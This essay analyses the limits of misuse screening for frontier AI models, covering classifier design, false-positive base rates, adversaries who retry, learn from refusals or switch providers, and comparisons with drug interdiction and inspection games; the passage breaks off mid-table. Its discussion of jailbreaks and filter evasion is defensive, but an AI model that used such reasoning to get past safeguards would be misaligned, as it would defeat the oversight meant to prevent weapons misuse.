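# How much AI misuse can screening stop when adversaries adapt?

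## What is misuse screening, and what would it mean for it to work?

Misuse screening is the automatic checking of requests, outputs, orders or goods to block harmful use. Airports screen bags, customs services screen freight, and companies that make synthetic DNA screen the sequences customers order. The developers of the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, screen conversations. Their software checks what a user asks and what the model writes, and cuts off the exchange if the content looks like help with a biological weapon, a chemical attack or a break-in to a computer network.

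Screening is difficult because the same help often serves good and bad ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an announcement about one of the company's Claude models, gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists have to make by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. A developer may have little more than the wording of a request to tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker, and an attacker can choose that wording.

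Harmful requests change from month to month because the people who send them, called adaptive adversaries, notice which ones fail and change what they do. Screening would be a fairly ordinary engineering problem if the requests stayed the same. Most of the uncertainty about what it can achieve comes from these adversaries.

### What surrounds a frontier model

The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, describes misuse safeguards in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* as technical measures that keep users from getting harmful information or actions out of an AI system. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) list the measures they expect a frontier company to use, and real systems look much like their list.

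The innermost measure is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests, such as a direct question about how to make a nerve agent. People get around this training with jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse. The worst kind is a universal jailbreak, a reusable prompt technique that defeats a model's safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain.

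Developers therefore add classifiers, which are programs that score an item and flag it when the score passes a set threshold. A classifier used around an AI model is usually another, smaller AI model. Anthropic trains its own on synthetic examples generated from a written list of rules. According to its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework and forbid help with synthesising the most tightly controlled chemicals. An input classifier scores the user's request, while an output classifier scores the answer as the model produces it and can stop the answer partway. A newer design scores the answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the question.

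Running a good classifier on every conversation costs money, so companies arrange classifiers in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a second, which is more accurate but needs more computing power. The first stage can tolerate more false alarms because a flagged conversation gets a second check instead of a refusal. In the final design, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the main model already computes while writing its answer. The full system adds roughly 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for Anthropic's first generation of classifiers.

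OpenAI describes a comparable two-tier monitor in the 2026 system card (the safety report published with a model) for its GPT-6 Astra model. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A second model, trained to reason about safety rules, then decides which threat category, if any, an answer falls into and blocks high-risk answers.

A flagged request doesn't have to be refused outright. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, an older, less capable model answered flagged requests, and users were notified of the switch. This makes a mistaken flag less disruptive, which affects how strict a filter can be.

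Screening can also look at a whole account, because some harmful projects show up only as a pattern, such as a user repeatedly asking slightly different versions of a forbidden question. OpenAI sends accounts that reach certain risk levels to deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. It can then add monitoring, move the account to stricter settings, or suspend or ban it. OpenAI warns users on its help pages that new activity that looks risky can prolong a period of extra checks. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that spread over many requests, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

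Human review is the last step and handles the fewest cases. In the design that Clymer and colleagues describe, a person looks at the record only when the incidents are egregious, and then reports the user to the authorities. An identity check verifies who a customer is and whether they have a legitimate need. It makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new name, and it lets the developer relax the filters for people it has vetted, such as virologists or security researchers.

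A layered defence is a series of safeguards, all of which an adversary must get past. OpenAI trains its models' refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

The performance of any such filter can be measured by its catch rate, the share of harmful attempts it stops, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful attempts it fails to stop. Lowering a given classifier's threshold for flagging raises both the catch rate and the false positive rate.

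SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra's safeguards for OpenAI using biology requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The false positive rate, the share of benign requests refused, also rose from 1% to 4.7%. The model and its safeguards both changed between the two tests, so a stricter threshold may not explain the whole difference, but the results fit the expected trade-off between stopping misuse and allowing benign requests.

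A better classifier can improve both numbers at once. OpenAI reports that on a broader set of its own tests, Astra beat its predecessor both at handling harmful requests safely and at avoiding needless refusals. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally flags harmful and dual-use research requests. But the announcement doesn't give a catch rate for either version, so it is hard to judge how much of the drop came from better discrimination and how much from leniency.

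An average false positive rate also hides how much more often some users are wrongly flagged than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first-generation classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless chemistry questions from a general exam set and 26% of those from a graduate-level set. On everyday traffic, the same generation refused well under 1% of harmless queries. A working chemist might have run into the filter all the time, even though most people would never have noticed it. Larger classifiers did better on the hard questions, which suggests that the errors were partly due to limited capability.

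### Ten dangerous requests in ten million

The third number, the base rate, is the share of all items that are harmful, and it matters more than people tend to expect. Nobody knows the base rate for AI models, but it is surely tiny for something like weapons development. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 10 are dangerous, and the filter has a catch rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

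The filter catches 9 or 10 of the dangerous requests. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,990, or about 10,000 harmless requests, so about one in a thousand flagged requests is dangerous.

Neither rate is fanciful. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their thresholds to flag 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, and Anthropic reports that its first-generation classifiers blocked 95% of the jailbreak attempts in one test. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*). With *b* at one in a million, the false positive rate decides nearly everything:

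| False positive rate | False alarms in 10 million requests | Real alarms, if the catch rate stays at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 in about 10,500 |
| 0.38% (Anthropic's first generation, live traffic) | 38,000 | 1 in about 4,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 in about 1,050 |
| 0.05% (Anthropic's second generation, live traffic) | 5,000 | 1 in about 530 |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 1 in about 2 |

To make even half the alarms real, the filter would have to be wrong about only one harmless request in a million.

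This limits what a company can do with a flag. Refusing to answer one harmless request in a thousand is a nuisance most users will tolerate, but reporting the senders of all 10,000 flagged requests to the police would be indefensible. A person could read each request, but at five minutes apiece that would take more than 800 hours to find nine or ten harmful ones. Reviewing only accounts with repeated flags reduces the work, and would reduce it a great deal if false alarms were random. But they fall on chemists and virologists, whose accounts are flagged repeatedly for the same reason an attacker's would be.

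It also limits how low the threshold can go. Suppose a stricter setting raised the catch rate from 95% to 99% and the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. On these 10 million requests, the company would stop an average of 0.4 more dangerous requests and refuse 90,000 more harmless ones. No one would accept that tradeoff to stop credit card fraud, but someone might to stop a pathogen that could start a pandemic. Anthropic accepted a similar tradeoff when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. By its own early count, its safeguards as a whole fired in just under 5% of sessions. This was bearable because users with harmless questions still got an answer from the weaker model. Even so, Anthropic called the safeguards stricter than ideal and loosened the biology filter within two months.

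### Four things that "stopping misuse" can mean

A company that says its filter stops 95% of misuse most likely means that the filter blocked 95% of the harmful requests in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, reports that its monitors had catch rates of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity on a fixed set of difficult examples. Such figures are useful for comparing versions of a filter. They are a poor guide to live use, where the company can count what it blocked but not what it missed, and where adversaries can send requests that aren't in the test set.

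The share of people stopped can be quite different from the share of attempts blocked. Take the ten dangerous requests again, and let the filter block nine. If ten people each tried once and gave up, the filter stopped nine of them, but if one person who needed a single answer made all ten requests, it stopped nobody. The share of attempts blocked can also understate how many people are stopped. OpenAI argues that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, with an attacker returning for help many times. Someone who needs all ten answers is still stopped if the filter lets one through. So the share of attempts blocked is a poor guide to the share of people stopped unless we know how often people retry and how many answers they need.

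Screening can also be judged by how much time and money persistent attackers need to get past it. Anthropic thinks that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is likely impossible, and wants any that remain to be "sufficiently slow and costly" that it can catch them before they are widely used. Clymer and colleagues measure the time an attack takes. Members of a red team, people paid to attack the safeguards, record how many hours they spend and how many harmful requests they get answered. The developer then adds hours for the account bans they would have faced, which it estimates in a separate test. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak with the research group's own automated toolkit. FAR.AI notes that this measures how hard an attack is to find and isn't a market price. An attacker with a better method would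 pay less.

Harm prevented is presumably what the public cares about, and it is the hardest of the four to measure. Clymer and colleagues try to estimate it from the time attackers spend. They start with a curve that relates the time a novice spends on an attack to its chance of success, and combine it with an estimate of how much time different novices are willing to spend. This gives the expected harm, which they calculate with no AI assistant, with an unguarded assistant, and with a guarded one. The safeguards' benefit is the expected harm with the unguarded assistant minus the expected harm with the guarded one. The guarded assistant's remaining contribution to risk is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm with no assistant.

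How much harm safeguards prevent depends on how much time would-be attackers are willing to spend, as well as how much time the safeguards add. In a hypothetical case, an attack takes 1,000 hours with an unguarded model, and safeguards add 100. Someone prepared to spend 1,050 hours gives up, but someone prepared to spend 2,000 carries on. The safeguards prevent a lot of harm if most would-be attackers are like the first person, and hardly any if most are like the second. Clymer and colleagues have to survey experts to estimate how much time attackers would spend, so the final number is only as good as the experts' guesses about people whom hardly anyone has studied.

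Harm also depends on what a blocked person does next. FAR.AI expects someone refused by one model to try several others. Switching to another route, supplier or method when one is guarded is called displacement, and it can mean that blocking an attempt prevents no harm. How easy it is to switch depends on coverage, the share of all routes or suppliers that screen. Some alternatives are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's filters.

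"Ceiling" here means the best result to expect on each of these four under deliberate evasion, given a tolerable false positive rate. Without that limit on false positives, a filter could reach a 100% catch rate by refusing everything. The four ceilings can differ widely, since a filter might delay determined people by months yet stop few of them.

### Why look at smuggling and airports

Evidence on AI filters is recent. Anthropic's first paper on its classifiers dates from January 2025, and most tests since have lasted weeks or months. Drug enforcement and airport security have faced a similar problem for decades. Both check enormous flows of mostly harmless goods and people for a few adversaries, who watch what gets through and adjust.

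They also have an independent way to estimate what they miss, which AI companies lack. For illegal drugs, analysts estimate how much producers make or users consume and compare it with seizures. This gives the interdiction rate, the share of a contraband flow that authorities seize or destroy. At airports, inspectors run covert tests in which testers pose as adversaries without the screeners' knowledge. The testers know how many forbidden items they carried, so they can count the ones that nobody found. Both methods have flaws, since the size of an illegal trade is itself an estimate and an inspector with a dummy weapon only imitates an attacker. But both try to count what got past screening, which a company can't do by counting the requests it blocked.

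## How does adaptation change a filter's catch rate?

A catch rate measured on a fixed set of requests shows how well a filter works against people who try only once, in a familiar way. Real adversaries can try again, work out what the filter detects, or go somewhere else, which all make the measured rate too optimistic. They can also decide an attempt isn't worth the risk, which helps the defender.

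### Retrying

Suppose a filter has a catch rate of *p* and an adversary can try *n* times without penalty. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the next, the filter catches all of them with probability *p*ⁿ, so at least one gets through with probability 1 − *p*ⁿ. With a 95% catch rate and 20 tries, that probability is 64%.

| Catch rate | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
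|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

A better filter mostly delays an adversary who can keep trying. If the filter catches a fraction *p* of attempts, the adversary needs an average of 1/(1 − *p*) tries to get one through, which is 20 for the 95% filter and 1,000 for the 99.9% filter. Making 1,000 tries by hand is a lot of work, but a program can do it easily.

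The picture changes if failed attempts have consequences. Let *s* be the chance that a caught attempt ends the adversary's whole campaign, whether because the developer bans them, the police call, or they lose their nerve. On the first try, the adversary gets through with probability 1 − *p*. With probability *p*(1 − *s*), the filter catches the attempt but the campaign survives, and the adversary is back where they started. If *Q* is the chance of eventual success, then *Q* = (1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *s*)*Q*, which rearranges to

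*Q* = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *s*)).

For a filter that catches 95% of attempts, *Q* is 100% when *s* is 0, because an adversary who can keep trying forever eventually gets through. *Q* falls to about 34% when one catch in ten ends the campaign, to 9.5% when half do, and to 5% when all do. The catch rate measured on single attempts therefore reflects an adversary's actual chance of success only if every catch ends the campaign.

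If a filter catches each attempt with probability *p*, and each catch ends the campaign with probability *s*, the adversary's odds of eventual success are (1 − *p*)/(*ps*). For a good filter, halving the miss rate therefore lowers those odds about as much as doubling *s*. A 95% filter where half of all catches end the campaign performs about as well as a 99% filter where a tenth do. If only one catch in a hundred ends the campaign, about half of adversaries eventually get past the 99% filter.

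OpenAI argues that an attacker has to come back for help many times, but this protects the public only when failed attempts carry some penalty for the attacker. Someone who needs *m* separate answers succeeds with probability *Q*ᵐ. At *s* = 0 that is still 100%, and needing ten answers instead of one only makes the job take ten times as long. At *s* = 0.1 the chance of getting even three answers past the 95% filter is about 4%.

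Raising *s* is hard. If only one flag in a thousand is real, as in the earlier example, a developer that bans users at their first flag will ban about a thousand innocent users for each attacker. Waiting for a third flag spares most of them, but it gives the attacker three tries, and so a 14% chance of getting past the 95% filter at least once. Because *s* refers to the campaign rather than one account, it is also close to zero if a banned user can return an hour later under another name, however many accounts the developer closes.

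The formulas assume that each try is independent. In practice this assumption fails, and adversaries can succeed less or more often than the formulas predict. If a filter always gives the same answer to the same request, repeating a blocked request achieves nothing. Adversaries also differ. Suppose the 95% catch rate is an average over two equal groups, one that the filter catches 90% of the time and one that it always catches. Twenty tries then get 44% of all adversaries through instead of 64%, because half of them never succeed. Adversaries who improve with practice succeed more often than the formulas predict. Failures can also be correlated across layers of screening, which is a separate problem.

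### Learning from refusals

Each refusal gives the adversary a little information about what the filter blocks. Suppose the catch rate against one person starts at 95% and falls by five points with each try, to 75% on the fifth. The chance of at least one success in five tries is then 56%, compared with 23% if they learned nothing. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* showed that for some simple classifiers an outsider can learn this way efficiently.

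*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game against a spammer who has fully learned how the filter works. The spammer can alter messages. Each alteration has a cost, and getting a message through is worth a fixed amount. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that would get a blocked message accepted, and makes them if they cost less than the message is worth. The designer then builds a new filter that accounts for these changes. For each message that arrives, the new filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into this one.

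The experiment used 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages, a catch rate of about 80%. After the simulated spammer adapted, it missed all 481. The redesigned filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. In a version where the spammer's changes had to preserve a message's meaning, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the redesigned one missed 164. The redesign therefore recovered much, but not all, of the loss.

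The drop from 80% to zero shows how little a static test can guarantee. The recovery is less reassuring than it looks because the new filter's designers knew exactly how the spammer would adapt, and the spammer had no chance to respond to the new filter in that test. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the redesigned filter beat an ordinary one in every round, but its performance kept swinging between two levels.

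They proved that the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, but only in a simplified case where each possible change to a message either costs one unit or is impossible. They left the general case open. They also assumed that each side knows the other's costs and payoffs and that the spammer plays optimally, though they called the assumption of optimal play in equilibrium analysis "highly unrealistic" for their problem.

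In a second line of theory, there is no back-and-forth, and the goal is a rule that still works after everyone has seen it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds. A player called Jury publishes a classifier, and a player called Contestant, who knows the classifier and the cost of every change, then adjusts to it. Jury wants to classify people by what they were before they adjusted.

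In the paper's example, a school notices that successful students come from homes with many books. If it admits students on that basis, parents will buy books. Suppose a family will buy up to 50 extra books to get a place, and the school wants the children whose homes had at least 100 to begin with. It can require 150. Families with 100 books will buy another 50, families with 99 won't buy the 51 they would need, and the school gets the students it wanted.

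Hardt and colleagues proved that a version of this trick works whenever costs are "separable", which roughly means that the cost of a change is a value set by where you end up minus a value set by where you started. For such costs, they gave an efficient method that gets arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. For general costs, even well-behaved ones, they proved that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method can handle every case unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. They tested their method on 7,076 posts, half of them spam, from a Brazilian site where people review places. It beat a standard classifier once there was a small amount of gaming, even when they had estimated the spammers' costs somewhat wrongly. The gaming was simulated, though, so the test doesn't show how real spammers would have responded.

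Raising the threshold also burdens honest people. The family with 100 books has to buy 50 more that it doesn't need, just to stand out from the families that would fake it. Similarly, in misuse screening, a virologist might have to document her work before she gets an answer. If she doesn't bother, the filter will wrongly block her as a false positive.

Both papers suggest that adaptation is limited by how much an adversary must give up to look harmless. A spammer can change a message's length freely, but a message without a link or a phone number may not sell anything. A filter's catch rate will collapse if it relies on features the adversary can change freely, and will fall less if it relies on features the adversary needs.

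Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping the rule secret is not a robust defence, because details leak and outsiders can learn from the decisions they see. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) analyses a defender who hides the classifier but designs it as if users knew it. This defender can mispredict how people will respond, because they are responding to their own estimate of the rule.

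People can also misjudge the rule when they have been told it. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) reports user experiments in which participants tended to underrate the most important feature and overrate the least important one, and did worse as the rule got more complicated. The paper also shows that such mistakes can hurt the defender, because deserving people can misjudge the rule and fall short while undeserving ones overshoot and get in.

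I expect attackers' clumsiness to help a misuse filter more often than it hurts, but only while each attacker works alone. If one skilled person shares a universal jailbreak, others can use it without learning how to evade the filter themselves.

### Displacement

An adversary blocked by one filter may find what they want from a supplier that doesn't screen. Suppose a filter stops 95% of the people who try to get past it, and 60% of those it stops then succeed elsewhere. The filter has kept only 38% of everyone who tried from getting help, although its measured catch rate is still 95%. The other route may be slower or worse, in which case the filter has reduced the harm without preventing it.

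Car theft is the classic case of criminals adapting to partial coverage. British manufacturers fitted steering locks to all new cars from 1971, but older cars did not get them. The British Home Office found that the locks protected the new cars, but that thieves had very probably turned to older ones. The older cars were eventually scrapped, and Webb (1994), in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*, found that the locks went on reducing theft for decades. The UK government's *Reducing criminal opportunity* is more cautious about the total effect, concluding that steering locks slowed the rise in vehicle theft but did not stop it, and that a second wave of devices followed, the most important being electronic immobilisers.

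Crime displacement is less common than people tend to assume. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a systematic review of 43 studies of measures covering medium-sized or large areas, found that it was not a usual result. Many offenders take opportunities they happen to come across and don't look for another when one disappears. This may be only slightly reassuring for AI screening, because someone refused by one AI model can open another in a new browser tab, which is easier than finding another car to steal. The people of most concern for weapons misuse are also unlikely to be acting on impulse.

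### Deterrence and the inspection game

Screening can also prevent attempts that nobody ever makes. Let *g* be what an adversary gains from success, *c* what they lose if the screener catches them, and *d* the chance of detection. An attempt is worth (1 − *d*)*g* − *dc* on average, which is positive only while

*d* < *g* / (*g* + *c*).

If someone values an answer at $1,000 and would lose only a $10 account if caught, the threshold catch rate for deterring them is 1,000/1,010, or about 99%. A 95% filter won't deter them, because they can still expect to gain about $40 on each try. If they would instead lose $4,000, perhaps through a lost job or a fine, the threshold falls to 20%. Even a poor filter that catches 30% of attempts would then leave them $500 worse off per try, on average.

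Mathematicians developed such inspection games for arms control in the 1960s, according to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002). *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives the same condition for a state tempted to break a treaty, and a similar one for ticket checks on public transport. A passenger who dodges the fare saves the fare but risks the fine, so inspectors need to check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, that is 5%.

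Munich's real figures roughly fitted this rule, but the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, though in theory they should break even. One reason Avenhaus gives is that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time. These dodgers were therefore checked less often than passengers in general.

Avenhaus also proves that openness can help an inspector whose checks sometimes produce false alarms. If the inspector decides each time whether to check, some cheating persists in equilibrium. If the inspector instead credibly commits in public to a high enough detection rate, the other side's best response is to obey the rules. A developer might get some of the same benefit by announcing that it screens and acts on what it finds, without disclosing how.

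Human review and audits cover only a sample of cases, which an observant adversary can exploit. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than time periods and an adversary who can count them. With one inspection, two periods, and a penalty as large as the gain, the inspector should check in the first period with probability one third. A higher probability would leave the second period unguarded too often. A detected violation ends the game, which corresponds to *s* = 1 in the retry formula. Von Stengel contrasts this with earlier models in which play continues after detection, as at *s* = 0.

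Security games extend the idea to several targets. Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, describe the standard version, in which a defender with limited guards commits to a random schedule and an attacker studies it before choosing where to strike. Their worked example has two guards and four targets:

| Target | Attacker's gain if unguarded | Attacker's loss if guarded | Best chance of a guard |
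|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 2/3 |

Each figure in the last column is *g*/(*g* + *c*) for that target, and the figures add up to exactly two guards. With this coverage, the attacker can expect to gain nothing from any target. If the defender instead guards the fourth and most valuable target all the time, the one remaining guard can't cover the other three well enough, and at least one of them becomes worth attacking, which is another case of displacement.

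Every Stackelberg game has a solution of this kind, and agencies have used the approach since 2007, first for road checkpoints at Los Angeles airport and later for US air marshals. The basic model assumes the attacker knows the guards' schedule and always picks the best target. Sinha and colleagues call full rationality unrealistic in many settings, such as poaching. Researchers have therefore turned to models in which attackers favour better options but don't always choose the best. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) traces the first field use of these models to PROTECT, a system that schedules US Coast Guard patrols. *Learning Bounded Rationality Models of the Adversary in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) models attackers who also adjust to their own past successes and failures.

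The rational model can also be too pessimistic about deterrence. If inspectors choose how often to inspect, game theory predicts that a harsher penalty won't reduce crime, because inspectors will inspect less until crime is as tempting as before. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested this with 196 people in a laboratory. Some could steal from each other, and others could pay to inspect them. The theory predicted that raising the penalty from 6 points to 25 would cut inspections from 83% to 20% and leave theft at 50%. Both fell, but inspections fell by less than predicted. An automatic filter won't cut back on inspections as a paid inspector might, but the company that runs it can loosen the threshold.

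In the inspection game, a heavy penalty can make up for a low chance of detection, but real offenders don't seem to weigh the two equally. The criminologist Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes from the research that the certainty of apprehension deters more effectively than the severity of punishment. Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. Deterrence depends on the risk people perceive, so a thief who can't tell which cars carry hidden trackers has reason to be wary of all of them. This evidence supports screening with consequences more than screening alone, because a refusal that carries no penalty isn't apprehension.

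Deterrence can lower a filter's catch rate even as fewer people get past it. Farrell and Brown (2015) report that as car security improved, theft by adolescents fell disproportionately, which fits the idea that novices give up more easily. Suppose 80 novices and 20 experts are considering misuse, and a filter catches novices 99% of the time and experts 60% of the time. If everyone tries once, the catch rate is 91% and about nine people get through. If 70 of the novices are too worried to try, the catch rate among the remaining 30 people drops to 73%, but only about eight get through.

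## What share of smuggled drugs is intercepted, and what happens when more is seized?

Published figures for the share of smuggled cocaine that authorities intercept range from about 2% to well over half, mostly because they count different things. Some cover the whole world and others a single set of border crossings, and they don't all measure cocaine in the same way.

The interdiction rate for cocaine is the share of the total flow that authorities seize. They can weigh what they seize, but analysts have to work out the total from estimates of production and use, and sometimes from shipments that intelligence agencies hear about. The Congressional Research Service's *Illicit Drug Flows and Seizures in the United States* (2019) describes US data on drug flows as often estimated and incomplete, and notes that border seizures don't reflect everything that comes in.

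### Why the world figure looks so high

Governments reported seizing 694 tonnes of cocaine in 2010. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimated that producers made between 788 and 1,060 tonnes that year. Dividing seizures by production would suggest that the world's police forces and navies stopped between 65% and 88% of all cocaine, which seems implausibly high.

In its World Drug Report for 2012, quoted on Drug Policy Facts' *Interdiction* page, UNODC explained why total cocaine seizures can't be compared directly with estimated manufacture. The manufacture estimate is in tonnes of pure cocaine, but the seizure total also includes the weight of moisture, impurities and cutting agents. The seizure total probably also counts some loads twice, because a large seizure at sea often involves several agencies or countries, and more than one may report it.

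Hardly anyone has the data to correct for this. According to UNODC's *Drug Trafficking and Cultivation*, a guide to the office's statistics, an accurate adjustment would need the purity of each seizure or a properly weighted average, and is generally not feasible. As a rough illustration, if a tenth of the reported weight in 2010 was double counting and the rest was 70% pure, the 694 tonnes shrink to 437 and the interdiction rate falls to between 41% and 55%. If a fifth was double counting and the rest was 50% pure, the rate falls to between 26% and 35%. Both corrections lower the rate, so for any given estimate of manufacture the simple ratio is an upper bound.

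The trend in the interdiction rate is a little easier to estimate than its level, because an error that stays the same from year to year cancels out. UNODC found that cocaine manufacture rose by 75% between 2010 and 2020, while seizures rose by 125%, to 1,424 tonnes. If the purity of seized cocaine held steady, the interdiction rate rose by about 29% relative to its 2010 level (2.25/1.75 ≈ 1.29). UNODC also concluded that the rate had risen, with a caveat about purity, but said the increase wasn't enough to reduce the amount left for users.

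Both can be true because production also grew. Suppose the interception rate rose from 35% to 45%. For every 100 tonnes that producers made in 2010, 65 got through. By 2020 they were making 175 tonnes, and 96 got through, so the market received almost 50% more even though a larger share was intercepted.

Interception rates also vary widely by route. UNODC estimated in 2009 that authorities intercepted about a fifth of opiates trafficked worldwide, but only 4% to 5% of those trafficked through Central Asia to Russia.

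### How the United States gets 2%

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) publishes a far lower figure, which it calls the cocaine seizure effectiveness rate. The best-known value, 2.1%, comes from the 2021 edition of its Border Security Metrics Report, excerpted in Drug Policy Facts' *US Cocaine Seizure Effectiveness Rate, 2016-2020*. Customs officers had seized about 19,000 kilograms, against an estimated flow of 905,000. The text of that edition dates these figures to 2019, but the table in a later edition lists them under fiscal year 2020, which is presumably right.

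The later edition, which DHS sent to Congress in January 2025, gives seven years of data:

| Fiscal year | Seized at all ports of entry (tonnes) | Seized at land crossings (tonnes) | Estimated flow (tonnes) | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 24.0 | 9.1 | 1,274 | 1.9% |
| 2017 | 28.3 | 10.8 | 1,136 | 2.5% |
| 2018 | 25.8 | 10.0 | 1,187 | 2.2% |
| 2019 | 40.5 | 9.0 | 849 | 4.8% |
| 2020 | 19.3 | 7.0 | 905 | 2.1% |
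| 2021 | 35.0 | 10.7 | 1,174 | 3.0% |
| 2022 | 26.2 | 10.6 | 1,187 | 2.2% |

DHS defines the rate as a measure of land crossings but calculates it from seizures at all types of ports of entry. It has to divide by the cocaine flow across all routes because the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the flow estimate, doesn't report how much comes by land. Counting only land seizures would lower the 2020 figure to 0.8%, but that would compare seizures on one route with the flow across all of them.

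To estimate the flow, the agency starts with the cocaine that leaves South America for the United States. It subtracts what authorities are known to have removed on the way, what people along the route consumed, and what is known to have gone to other countries. The remainder is the cocaine available to enter the United States. The 2% is therefore the share that customs officers find of the cocaine that earlier efforts missed. It leaves out the Coast Guard's seizures at sea, the Border Patrol's seizures between official crossings, and everything that police find inland.

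The overall interception rate can therefore be much higher than the 2% seized at the last stage. Suppose 100 tonnes leave the laboratories. South American police seize 25 tonnes, navies seize a tenth of the remaining 75, and customs officers find 2% of what is left. Together they stop about 34 tonnes, of which customs officers find just over one.

The US flow estimates also seem too high. DHS reports that more than 2,900 tonnes of cocaine moved in 2016 through the transit zone, the stretch of the eastern Pacific and the Caribbean that smugglers cross on the way north. But the whole world made no more than about 1,900 tonnes of pure cocaine even in 2020, based on the UN figures above. Impurities and later revisions to the UN series could each account for some of the gap. DHS acknowledges that its figures for the sea flow don't match other government estimates of production and consumption.

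If the estimated flow of drugs is too high, the calculated interdiction rate is too low. If the true flow into the United States in 2020 was half the official estimate, customs officers found 4.2% of it, which is double the official rate but still very low. The main finding therefore holds even if the flow estimate is far off. Year-to-year changes are less reliable. The jump to 4.8% in 2019 reflects both high seizures and a drop in estimated flow, and DHS has since revised that year's flow because some events were entered in the database late.

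The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined these metrics repeatedly. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026) found that 19 of the 40 metrics in the latest edition differ in scope or calculation from their definitions in law, and that DHS has no systematic way to identify the limits of its data. In one table, DHS transposed two digits and reported 5,218 maritime threats instead of 2,518. GAO didn't single out the cocaine rate, but these findings are a reason to treat it as a rough guide.

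### Searching people at random

An audit would avoid the need to estimate the flow. Under a programme called COMPEX, US customs thoroughly searches a random sample of travellers whom officers were about to wave through. The share of the sample carrying something illegal gives an estimate for everyone else who was waved through. Adding the violations that officers found in the ordinary way gives an estimated total, which can be used to calculate the catch rate.

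This is probably the soundest way to measure what border screening misses, although it assumes that the thorough search finds everything. It also requires many searches, because the base rate is low. If one traveller in 10,000 is carrying drugs, a random sample of 10,000 will contain one smuggler on average, and often none. DHS says that COMPEX has too small a sample and too few positive findings to estimate how many people enter unlawfully through ports of entry. DHS can't enlarge the sample without delaying legitimate travellers.

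COMPEX stopped at land crossings in March 2020, when the pandemic cut travel, and was scaled back at airports. It was still suspended in February 2024 while officials reviewed its methods, and they told GAO it would not run in fiscal year 2026. The United States has therefore gone several years without its most direct measure of what border officers miss.

### Ten missed targets

The Coast Guard calculates its own rate for cocaine at sea. It counts the cocaine it seizes, plus any it sees smugglers throw overboard, sink or destroy because of its actions. It divides this by the total known flow on noncommercial vessels through the transit zone. The known flow comes from a government database of known and suspected drug movements, which the agencies involved reconcile at quarterly meetings.

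GAO's *Coast Guard* (2026) lists the results for ten years:

| Fiscal year | Cocaine removed, as a share of known flow | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 11.2% | 13.7% |
| 2016 | 7.0% | 11.5% |
| 2017 | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| 2018 | 7.2% | 10.0% |
| 2019 | 9.4% | 10.0% |
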